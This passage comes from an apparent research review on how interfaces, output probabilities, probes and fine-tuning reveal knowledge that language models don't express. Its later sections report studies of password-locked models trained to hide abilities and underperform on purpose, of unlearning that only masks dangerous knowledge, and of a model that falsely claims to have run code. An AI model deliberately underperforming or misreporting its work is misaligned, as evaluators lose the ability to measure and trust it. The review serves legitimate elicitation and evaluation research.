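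The generated interfaces raised the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts by an average of 4.5 percentage points over smolagents, one of the text programs. More than two-fifths of that gain came from one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which solved 47.7% with generated interfaces and 30.0% with smolagents. The same model solved 50.0% with mini-swe-agent, another text program, so most of its apparent benefit came from the choice of text program. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison measures complete systems and doesn't isolate the effect of the interface.

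Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the interface's effect. They kept each model's lookups fixed, replaced only the interface it had built with one from a small model trained for that job, and let the original model finish the task. Average success rose for all five models they tested, by between 2.4 and 8.8 points, including a rise from 31.6% to 40.3% for Claude Opus 5. The new interface was better at collecting the missing details, and the main model's weights hadn't changed. But the experiment compared two generated interfaces rather than an interface with a chat, and a language model again played the user.

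In a separate comparison of 100 tasks, human reviewers needed an average of 1.2 rounds of dialogue with the generated interface and 3.4 with text. The researchers had selected tasks on which the interface had worked in all three simulated sessions, so this result is close to its best case. When the generated interfaces failed, they could be worse than a text box. In 52.0% of the failures the researchers examined, the simulated user could not operate the interface successfully. One form allowed only one choice when the user needed several, a problem that someone in a chat could have solved by typing a sentence.

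### Branching editors for base models

Someone using a base model doesn't need conversational turns. In a branching editor, the user writes the start of a text, the model offers several continuations, and the user picks one and asks for more. If a branch goes wrong, the user returns to an earlier point, and the abandoned text drops out of the prompt. Unlike most chat interfaces, the editor uses no chat template, shows the user several samples, and lets the user remove mistakes from the context.

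Branching can, in principle, make success much more likely. Suppose a text has five steps and the model continues correctly at each step 30% of the time. A single attempt has a 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, chance of success. If the editor shows four continuations at each step and the user always recognises a correct one, the chance rises to (1 − 0.7⁴)⁵, or about 25%. Four complete attempts require the same amount of text but have only about a 1% chance of including a correct one.

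Success with such an editor is also hard to interpret. In this calculation, the user has to recognise the right continuation five times, and each choice adds information that the model didn't have, so a knowledgeable user could steer a weak model to a correct answer. A fair test would need users who don't know the answer, or an automatic rule for choosing, and would compare the results with those from the same base model writing the same amount of text without branching.

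*Do Conversational Interfaces Limit Creativity?* (2025) describes a graph-based tool for creative writing and a baseline chat window. In early tests, the model Mistral 7B worked in the graph tool but not in the chat, so the researchers chose a related model that kept better track of the conversation. This is an example of an interface effect, though observed informally and in only one small model. Better stories from such a tool wouldn't show that a model can recall more facts.

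### Tools and agents

Document search, programming tools and agents can improve answers, but often by giving the model something it had not learned. Command R+ searched the web before replying in the medical trial, so its answers can't be credited to stored knowledge alone. If a model answers 40% of questions by itself and 90% with a search engine, the increase doesn't show that it already knew the extra answers.

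Information about the user's situation is different from information that replaces the model's knowledge. If a form records that a headache came on suddenly, the model still has to know what that can mean, but if a search returns a page explaining that sudden headaches can signal a haemorrhage, the model only has to read it. A retrieved document can also state some facts and prompt the model to recall others. To separate these effects, researchers could remove every passage that contains the answer and see how much of the improvement remains.

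When a model uses a programming tool to do a calculation, writing a correct program shows that it knows the method, but the computer does the arithmetic. A notes file adds no outside information, so an improvement from it is better evidence that the model could already do the task but had nowhere to keep intermediate results.

Developers can also build a model into software that people already use. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya, where some clinicians had help from a language model within the electronic medical record and others used the record without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of the other patients, with no significant difference after adjustment. Nobody in the trial used a chat window, so the result doesn't show whether building the model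 into the record worked better or worse than chat.

Agents combine many of these changes, since they can look things up, run programs, ask the user questions and try again after a failure. The agents in *When Interfaces Speak* needed flight and customer records that no model could have learned in training. When an agent scores higher than a chat, the difference therefore combines the effects of better access to the model's knowledge, new information and extra attempts. To attribute the difference to the interface, researchers would have to give both versions the same records, tools and number of attempts.

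## Reading knowledge from probabilities and internal states

People who use a model through any of these interfaces see only what it writes or builds. Researchers who have the model's weights can also read the probabilities it gives to possible answers and the activations behind them. Either may point to a correct answer missing from the model's text. But to read them, researchers have to add something, such as a list of candidate answers or a trained probe, that may itself supply part of the answer.

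### Comparing sentences and asking about them

A researcher can test whether a model has learned verb agreement by giving it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. Researchers can also compare the probabilities of whole sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". These differ in only one word, so sentence length and word frequency have little effect on the comparison.

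The researcher can instead number the two sentences, put them in a prompt and ask which is better English. The model then has to understand the question, compare the sentences and match its preference to a number. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on three Flan-T5 models and three models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. They tested grammar, word prediction and plausibility, such as whether an archer is more likely to release an arrow or an interview. Comparing probabilities directly almost always did at least as well as asking. The less a prompt resembled plain word prediction, the less its results agreed with those from the direct comparison.

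Hu and Levy also used probabilities to read the answers to their questions, comparing the probability of "1" with that of "2", or "Yes" with "No". Unlucky sampling therefore can't explain the gap, but a bias towards one answer might explain some of it. In one test, the models saw a single sentence and were asked whether it was good English. A model that always favours "Yes" fails this test even if it favours "Yes" more strongly for grammatical sentences. Showing the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences together improved the results of every model that had done better than chance.

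In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) borrowed the term "task demands" from developmental psychology for requirements unrelated to the ability being tested. They expected these demands to matter more for weaker models, as they do for younger children. In 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the gap between scores on easier and harder tests of the same ability generally narrowed as models grew. The trend was statistically significant for grammar, word prediction and number puzzles, but not for trick arithmetic questions. In the Pythia models, the gap hardly changed with size on several tasks. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten points during its training, and the easier tests revealed its abilities earlier.

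Some of these gaps may not reflect a hidden ability. For the puzzles and trick questions, Hu and Frank compared writing an answer with choosing one from a list, where guessing succeeds more often. On the trick questions, small models gave the right answer slightly higher probability than the tempting wrong one, but they gave other, stranger answers higher probability than either. The grammar test is a fairer comparison because guessing is right 50% of the time with either method.

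### Whether a failed answer shows a missing competence

Hu and Levy's interpretation depends on separating what a model has learned from what it does when asked. They quote an objection from the linguist Roni Katzir, who argues of language models that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". As they understand him, a person who makes a grammatical slip can correct it with more time, but more time doesn't help a language model because it always computes the same probabilities from the same text. Hu and Levy reply that competence could mean the probabilities a model gives to sentences, and performance its answers to questions about those sentences.

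Katzir's point about time is too strong, because Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues found that filler text before the answer gave Gemini-2.5-Flash more computation and improved its recall. But he is right that nothing outside the network stands between the probabilities and the answer, whereas a baby's poor control of its hands can keep it from showing what it knows. If a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence but picks the other one when asked, the probability test shows that it has learned the grammar. The model still lacks the ability to report which sentence it rates as more probable, so it gives bad advice to someone who wants their grammar checked.

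### When probabilities misstate the answer

Probabilities can also make a chat model look worse than its written answers do. Many testing programs score multiple-choice questions by checking which option letter has the highest probability as the first token of the reply. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option picked this way with the option that six chat models chose in their written replies. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, the two differed for 51.4% of questions with Llama-2-7B, 13.2% with Llama-2-70B and 9–15% with three models from Mistral.

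A chat model may open its reply with "Sure" and name an option later, so its first token may not show which option it chooses. This may also have lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score on the factual quiz. In *Look at the Text*, a follow-up study by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), Llama-2-7B scored 41.0% when the researchers read its written answers and 34.9% when they used the first token. Gemma-7B scored 50.8% and 30.2%. Written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the researchers reordered the options or added typing errors, except in a Mistral model whose first token usually matched its text.

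These results don't contradict Hu and Levy, whose direct method scores ordinary sentences, so researchers don't need to ask the model a question. In the first-token method, researchers ask a question and take the answer from the probabilities of the reply's first token, but the model may not begin its reply with the answer. Probabilities are most useful when the model would plausibly write the scored text at that point.

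Outsiders often can't measure either kind of probability in commercial models. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI stopped letting users of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct request the probability of a token of their choice. Companies reveal even less about activations, so almost all research on internal states uses open models.

### Hidden knowledge as a ranking

The most careful attempt to measure facts that a model encodes but doesn't express is the study by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues. They start by collecting correct and plausible wrong answers to a question, then pair every correct answer with every wrong one. A scoring method gives each answer a number, and the model's knowledge of the fact under that method is

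K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

One of their example questions is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how Gemma-2-9B scored six answers. For the fourth column, the researchers showed the model each answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability that it would say so.

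| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. When answers are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K, the share of pairs ranked correctly, is 3/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, although it gives even its top-ranked answer less than a 50% chance of being right.

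The full study tested the chat models Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each answered about 1,700 questions on book authors, product makers, musicians' record labels and people's spouses. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the official answer if it was missing and had another language model mark them all. The probe had a higher K than the best output-based score for every model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For example, if the best output-based score ranked half the pairs correctly, a probe with a 40% higher K would rank 70% of them correctly.

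Gekhman and colleagues report that in 9% of questions, the probe ranked the official answer above every wrong one even though that answer appeared in none of the model's 1,000 samples. The figure falls to 7.2% when limited to questions where every sample was wrong and the official answer had a probability below 1%. This limit excludes the B58 question, because the model wrote "Volvo", though never "Volvo Buses". Every sample was wrong in 56% of questions, and the probe ranked the right answer first in only about one in eight of these.

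A probe also can't help much if the model never generates the right answer. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of questions correctly on average. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the official answer to the samples whenever it was missing, but users can't do this unless they already know the answer.

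### What the probe could have learned from its labels

The probe learned from 2,000 questions with marked answers, so its success might come from that training rather than from the model. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by testing the probe on different questions, so it could not have learned who makes the B58 from the marked answers. They also used a simple linear classifier, which did about as well with half as much training data.

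The scoring rule also guards against rewarding a probe that only detects whether a question is easy. Such a probe would separate right answers from wrong ones well across many questions, but it would gain nothing on K, which only compares answers to the same question. The researchers trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing the model's correct answer with a wrong one it had also produced, so that the probe would learn to recognise correctness rather than the model's general familiarity with a topic. They did not test whether other training methods would have caused the problems they were trying to avoid.

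These controls make it unlikely that the probe learned the facts themselves from its training labels, but it could still have used clues in the answers. The correct answers in its training matched the answer key exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which can produce odd wording. The test included official answers that the researchers added from the same key, so a probe that had learned to favour tidy names might have ranked them too highly. The same record label could also be the right answer to both a training question and a test question. A classifier that saw only the text of the answers would show how much these clues contribute.

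Another control is to read a different model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained classifiers to predict from the question whether a model would answer correctly. On standard tests, the classifiers did no better with the model's own activations than with another model's. The researchers suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. Their result doesn't apply directly to Gekhman and colleagues, who ranked answers to the same question. But the same control is worth running on those rankings, since a second model might encode the right answer just as well.

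### Whether better questions would close the gap

Gekhman and colleagues count knowledge as hidden only if the probe outperforms every possible output-based score, but they tried just three: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the model's judgement of whether the answer was correct. The last was the best in every test, and it accounts for the small gap in Llama. A chat user can get the same benefit by asking the model to check a candidate answer.

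The comparison favoured the probe in two ways. The probe learned from 2,000 marked examples, while the output scores used none. A fairer test would train a classifier on the three output scores using the same examples. Gekhman and colleagues also didn't optimise their prompts. They accept that a better instruction might help considerably, although the versions they tried made little difference once the models gave the right kind of answer.

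Their prompt also told the model to return only the answer, which left it no room to think first. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues found that thinking improved other models' recall on questions from the same collection, so some of the answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples might appear if the model could think. Because all 1,000 samples used this restrictive prompt, they don't show that only a probe could find the missing answers.

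### A right ranking with the wrong cutoff

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) traced where a model's judgement gets lost. The researchers gave models the premises of a logical argument and asked whether a possible conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had one detail changed. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "YES" every time.

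For each conclusion, the researchers subtracted the model's score for "NO" from its score for "YES". They also trained a probe on the activations and tested it on forms of argument that weren't in its training data. The last two rows of the table show how often a randomly chosen valid conclusion would rank above a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Measure (%) | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
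|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free-form answers | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Ranking by the lead of YES over NO | 88.7 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| Ranking by the probe | 96.4 | 98.9 | 98.9 |

The smallest model always scored "YES" highest, but the size of its lead separated valid from invalid conclusions well. For example, if "YES" leads by about 5 points for valid conclusions and 3 for invalid ones, the model says "YES" to both, although a cutoff at 4 would separate them. When Villuri and colleagues fitted such a cutoff on other arguments, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, and letting the model reason first raised accuracy to 90.2%. A chat user could add examples or ask the model to reason first without access to its internals.

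The 8B model instead answered 113 questions without writing either "YES" or "NO", which explains why it did worse than the 4B model when it could write freely. Chat training didn't create the smallest model's bias toward "YES", since its base version also answered "YES" to nearly every question.

A probe can also use clues that have nothing to do with the argument. When the premises were removed, a probe still ranked 81.7% of pairs correctly, apparently because some of the altered conclusions were implausible on their own. So the researchers built a second task without such clues, in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a claim about where it ends up. On routes of two or three moves, the smallest model's probe ranked 70.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 58.7% for its outputs. On longer routes, both were close to chance. These results are evidence that a probe doesn't find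 an answer the model hasn't worked out, and that a model can contain a modest amount of information that doesn't reach its outputs.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. That is well supported for their logic task, but a cutoff can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues. Moving a cutoff changes which answers count as correct but not their order, and K depends only on the order. The comparable figure is the difference between the last two rows of the table, which was about 8 points in the smallest model and 1 point in the larger two. The difference might be larger for rare facts, which this experiment didn't test.

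They also found a more serious problem for earlier work on probes. When models had to write a conclusion, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted whether it was right at least as well as a probe did. For the 4B model, the visible features did better by 12 to 13 points. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot in the text. Visible features reveal less when the answer is a short name, but the result shows why studies of internal states need to compare probes with predictions made from the text alone.

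### What probes detect in false answers

Even a probe that detects something internal to the model may not be detecting truth. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* that probes could detect errors in a model's answers, but a probe trained on one skill didn't work on others. Servedio et al. (2025) object that many such studies used artificial statements, which may be easier to classify than the false statements a model writes itself.

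*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. It distinguishes two kinds of false answer. One produces activations that form their own clusters and are easy to detect. The other produces activations that largely overlap with those of true answers, so the usual detection methods fail. Answering "BMW" when asked who made the Volvo B58 could be an error of the second kind, because the model may have learned a real connection between BMW and the name B58.

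Researchers could interpret these signals more confidently if they knew what the model's training data contained. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of both outputs and internal states rarely check this. If the data never mentioned who made the B58, a high score for "Volvo Buses" would be a good guess based on the name of the bus.

### Economic figures that the model may never have seen

In *Revealing economic facts*, a Bank of England study, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) show how far reading internal states can go beyond stored facts. They gave open chat models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and compared the number each model wrote with an estimate from its activations. To make the estimate, they fitted a linear formula to the activations for places whose true figures they knew, then applied it to other places. For US counties,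 they always tested the formula on states left out of the fitting.

For common statistics such as population, the model's text was at least as good as the formula. For rarer ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days behind on payments, the formula was much better. The researchers scored both methods by how well they ranked places or companies, using a rank correlation in which 1 means a perfect match. The formula's correlation was about 0.16 higher on average for Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The text also tended to repeat a few round numbers, while the formula gave varied estimates that were rarely exact.

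Changing the prompt didn't remove the difference in accuracy between the model's written estimates and the formula's. An unfinished sentence produced more accurate written estimates on average than a question, a prompt with examples or a request to reason step by step. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, wrote better estimates than the ordinary model it was built from, but the formula still did better than both.

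Buckmann and colleagues think the activations contain general knowledge about places and companies, and don't claim that the models had memorised these figures. If the activations encode how rich and how urban a county is, a formula can learn from known cases how these traits relate to mortgage arrears. The link to arrears may then come from the researchers' data rather than from the model. The results for US companies fit this explanation. For most company statistics, the formula did equally well when the prompt left out the statistic and gave only the company's name and the year.

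The study is therefore good evidence that models encode more about places and companies than their written estimates reveal, but weak evidence that a chat hides the figures themselves. The formula often needed only a few dozen known figures, so an analyst with an open model and some official data could use the method.

### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so a researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. LatentQA, a method that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt published in 2024, trains a second language model to answer questions about the first model's activations in ordinary language. Researchers can then ask about things for which nobody has built a probe.

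The second model has its own knowledge and can make things up. If it reads Gemma's activations for the B58 question and answers "Volvo Buses", the name may come from its own training. Plausible wording doesn't show where the answer came from, since language models write plausibly with or without relevant information.

One check is to ask the second model the same question with activations from an unrelated prompt. If it still outputs "Volvo Buses", the answer didn't come from the original activations. A stronger check uses a fact that researchers invented and trained only the first model on, because the second model could then get it only from the activations. To find out whether the first model also uses the information, researchers can change the activations, as in the test with Maxi's chocolate.

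## Fine-tuning as a test of what a model could already do

When neither a better prompt nor a probe finds an ability, researchers can fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of a task) and then test it on new examples. If very little training produces a large gain, the model probably had the ability already, because a handful of examples can't teach a skill as complex as programming.

It is hard to tell whether fine-tuning uncovered an ability or supplied it. Prompts raise the same problem. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself provide the ability. For translating French words, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary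 isn't. By the same standard, training on one translated sentence is like giving the instruction, while training on 10,000 translated words is like giving the dictionary.

A little training can also teach a model something new, such as a short rule. A model that can already add could learn from two or three examples to add one to every sum, even if it had never seen that convention. The quick gain would come from combining the new rule with an existing skill. Slow gains are ambiguous too. A model that needs 50,000 examples may have learned the task from them, or it may have had the ability all along and needed a lot of training to start using it.

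Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that a gain after training doesn't by itself show whether the model already had the ability. On their definition, training elicits an ability if it makes outputs the model could already produce in practice more likely, and creates one if it extends what the model can produce in practice. That range depends on how many samples one can draw. Someone who asks once is very unlikely to see an answer with a probability of one in 10,000, but someone who draws tens of thousands of samples will probably get it. The source of the training examples also matters, because examples written by a stronger model can pass on skills that the weaker one never had.

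### How few parameters are enough

Researchers can limit how much a model learns from fine-tuning by restricting how many of its parameters can change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) trained only a random selection of parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If the pretrained model scored 40% and the fully fine-tuned one 80%, the partly trained models would score up to 60% and about 78%, respectively. As the number of trained parameters increased, recovery started slowly, sped up and then leveled off. The same S-shaped curve fitted results across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, including models trained to reason.

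So few parameters can't hold many new facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters hold 200 bits, enough for the answers to 100 four-option questions. But 200 bits is plenty for a habit such as replying with a single letter, and a model with no chat training may score badly mainly because it lacks such habits. The result is therefore good evidence that the training didn't supply the knowledge, but weaker evidence about how much of the gap came from hidden ability and how much from answer format.

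Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with the chat model Qwen2.5-7B. They froze its weights and added 13 adjustable numbers. Fixed random matrices spread the effect of these numbers across the model's layers. At 16 bits each, the numbers take up 26 bytes, the same as the sentence "Write all working in full." The table gives accuracy in percent after reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics problems. The last column averages six tests, including the two shown.

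| Trained parameters | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Math-500 | Six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 55.2 |

Training only thirteen numbers produced about two-thirds of the average gain from full training. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already stored the necessary knowledge and that training changed only its style, perhaps by making it write longer solutions. This is plausible because the thirteen numbers take up only 26 bytes, too little to hold much mathematics.

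Their headline result is less secure. In a separate experiment on GSM8K alone, training 13 parameters raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. But the same untrained model scores 88.2% in the table, which takes its untrained scores from other researchers. The 12-point difference between the two starting scores must come from how each group ran the test, so much of the 15-point gain may have come from adapting to one prompt or grading rule.

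The training method also mattered. When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 parameters on worked solutions instead of rewarding right answers, GSM8K accuracy reached only 83%. A tester who had tried only worked solutions would have underestimated the model, so a small gain from light training is poor evidence that an ability is missing. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, in which case the training partly brought out familiarity with the test.

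### Counting the bits learned from examples

The number of trained parameters is a crude measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model, because a large set of parameters may change very little. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much a model learns from its training examples that also helps it on new ones.

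Their method treats prediction as compression. If a model gives the right label a probability of *p*, a sender needs −log₂ p bits to tell it which label is right. That is 2 bits when p = 1/4, 1 bit when p = 1/2 and none when the model is already certain. During training, the model predicts each label before learning from it, so its early mistakes cost many bits and its later successes cost few. Excess description length (EDL) is the total cost of the *n* training labels minus what *n* new labels would cost with the finished model:

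EDL = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) − n × L

Here pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to the right label yᵢ for input xᵢ after training on the earlier examples, and L is the finished model's average loss per label on new examples.

Three imaginary models answer four-option questions and start by guessing, so each label takes 2 bits to encode at first. One already has the ability and answers every question correctly after a single example. Another lacks it, keeps guessing through four examples and then answers everything correctly. The third trains on random labels and never improves. The table shows each model's EDL in bits, with the EDL per example in brackets.

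| Model | After 1 example | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already has the ability | 2 (2) | 2 (0.5) | 2 (0.25) |
| Learns it from four examples | 0 (0) | 8 (2) | 8 (1) |
| Random labels | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

For the model that starts without the ability, the label in the first example takes 2 bits to encode and a new label would still take 2 bits, so its EDL after one example is 2 − 2 = 0. After four examples, the labels have taken 8 bits in total and a new one would take none, so its EDL is 8. Both successful models end with perfect scores, but the one that already had the ability needed a quarter as many bits. Its EDL per example falls from the start, while the other model's rises before it falls.

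The measure can't rule out that the model learned a short new rule. If a model lacked a two-bit convention and learned it from the first example, its row would look the same as the first row. Inputs can also carry information that EDL doesn't count. Suppose a training example asks whether Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and the label is "yes". Encoding the label takes about 1 bit, but the example states the whole fact.

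EDL also depends on settings such as the learning rate, so comparisons need the same training procedure. Learning an answer format causes rapid early progress that can hide the pattern of progress on the ability itself. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

### How eliciting and teaching differ in real models

*Bits That Count*, published in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that real models show different EDL patterns when training elicits an ability than when it teaches one. For comparable performance, eliciting took orders of magnitude less information than teaching. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large share of a model's best performance. The tasks covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, following instructions and multi-step reasoning.

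Donoway and colleagues give more detail in a preview of a companion study, which appears to be the same work. The study used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. As the researchers added examples, EDL per token fell steadily when training elicited an existing ability but rose at first when training taught a new one. Shuffling the labels brought EDL close to zero, which confirms that it doesn't simply measure the amount of training.

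The trained parameters could absorb about 0.01 to 0.1 bits each for eliciting, and more than 1 bit each for teaching, before they did worse than full fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues do not yet have a theory that explains these values.

In the most convincing check, the researchers taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, before training it on the target task. The model then needed 10 to 100 times less information for the target task, and the pattern changed from teaching to eliciting. This is strong evidence that prior skill produces the eliciting pattern. Inferring prior skill from the pattern is riskier, because learning a short rule the model lacked can also produce it.

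### Training on some facts and testing on others

When testing for factual knowledge, researchers can choose fine-tuning examples that don't teach the model the answers. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) studied whether "unlearning", further training meant to delete dangerous knowledge from a model, deletes facts or only makes them harder to reach.

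They divided the targeted facts into five sets of 157 and applied unlearning to all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on four sets and tested it on the fifth. The facts were independent, so learning when one event happened wouldn't help the model guess the date of another. Any facts that returned in the fifth set must still have been in the weights. The tests used major events of the twentieth century, exam questions from MMLU, and questions about dangerous knowledge, mostly with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

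Fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with each of three unlearning methods, provided the unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact. Guessing inflates this percentage, but not enough to explain it. If a model that originally scored 60% on four-option questions lost every fact, it would still score about 25% by guessing, which counts as 42% recovery. An 88% recovery would mean a score of about 53%.

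This is a better test of stored facts than a gain on questions resembling the training examples. But unlearning had suppressed the training and test facts in the same way, so undoing it for some could undo it for the rest. When a model fails to recall facts in an ordinary chat, the failures may not share a cause.

### Models with a deliberately hidden ability

In most fine-tuning experiments, nobody knows for certain what the model could do beforehand. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model organism, a model trained to hide an ability unless it is given a key. They then try to recover the ability without the key and compare the result with the model's performance with the key.

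Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then trained the models without the password, either by fine-tuning on good answers or by reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to tell whether an answer is right. The table compares the results with performance using the password.

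| Hidden ability | Fine-tuning on good answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Nearly full recovery from a few examples | Recovered most of it |
| Mathematics | Nearly full recovery from a few examples | Worked poorly from very weak starting answers |
| Explaining bugs in code | Large gain from a few examples, but not full recovery | Recovered most of it |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Nearly full recovery from several hundred examples | – |

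On the three tasks with long answers, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 worked little better than four. MMLU required more examples, probably because each answer is a single letter, which contains much less information than a program or a worked solution.

Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others. Examples from one area of mathematics restored performance across the subject, while mathematics examples helped with programming and programming examples helped with mathematics. This worked even when the researchers had locked the areas with different passwords. Algebra examples can't teach a model to program, so the training must have weakened a general tendency to answer badly.

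The quality of the examples limited how much hidden ability fine-tuning could recover. Locked models trained on answers from the older model Llama 7B, many of them wrong, did better than Llama 7B but stayed below their hidden level, however many examples they received. Testers may have the same problem with a very capable model if nobody can write answers as good as those it can produce. Reinforcement learning doesn't need good examples, but the mathematics model gave few right answers to reward because it was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solved the problems.

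In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained password-locked models and a new kind of model whose hidden abilities are harder to recover. They made the new kind using circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts the internal activations an ability depends on. On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the true ability of both kinds, while steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations, failed. On programming, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the new kind. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it, and found signs that combining methods helps.

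A prompt could reveal the hidden ability to choose an answer, but none of the prompts tested revealed the hidden ability to write a program. A chat user's failure to find a good prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do a task.

### Whether these results apply to ordinary failures

A password lock may be unusually easy to remove because the model has learned a single rule, to answer badly unless it sees the password, and a few examples can switch that rule off for every question. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on the weak model's own answers slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks. Those answers could not have taught the model to do better, so the training seems to have weakened the lock.

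Greenblatt and colleagues also tested whether a lock is harder to remove when it is present from the start of training. They trained small models of 18 million parameters on a toy task that applies a series of functions to four numbers. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning, but all of them eventually unlocked. The researchers acknowledge other differences from natural cases. They had trained most of their models to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability easier to elicit than it would normally be. The locked models' weak answers also gave reinforcement learning a starting point.

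Some evidence comes from models that nobody trained to hide anything, though it concerns tendencies rather than abilities. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which in response to certain rare prompts claims to have run code that it can't run. They trained a small set of added weights on examples of this behaviour, updating either a random 5% of those weights or all of them. The 5% version scored 64% as high as the full one. That ratio was zero for two behaviours that a large automated search had never found in the model, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs. Safety training probably discourages both more strongly than false claims about code, which may explain part of the difference.

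The same study gives a reason not to treat slow learning as a sign that an ability is missing. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and training 5% of the added weights was enough to make it do so in single replies. Getting it to answer English questions in modern Greek required training at least 25%, even though it could already write Greek and lacked only the tendency to reply in it. Kane and colleagues have not established how often their method misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there.

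Results from locked models are most likely to carry over when one fault affects many answers. For example, Qwen3-0.6B is biased towards "YES", and Villuri and colleagues largely corrected this by changing a single number, the cutoff. Replying too briefly and misusing an answer format are similar faults, and a few training examples could correct them across a whole test.

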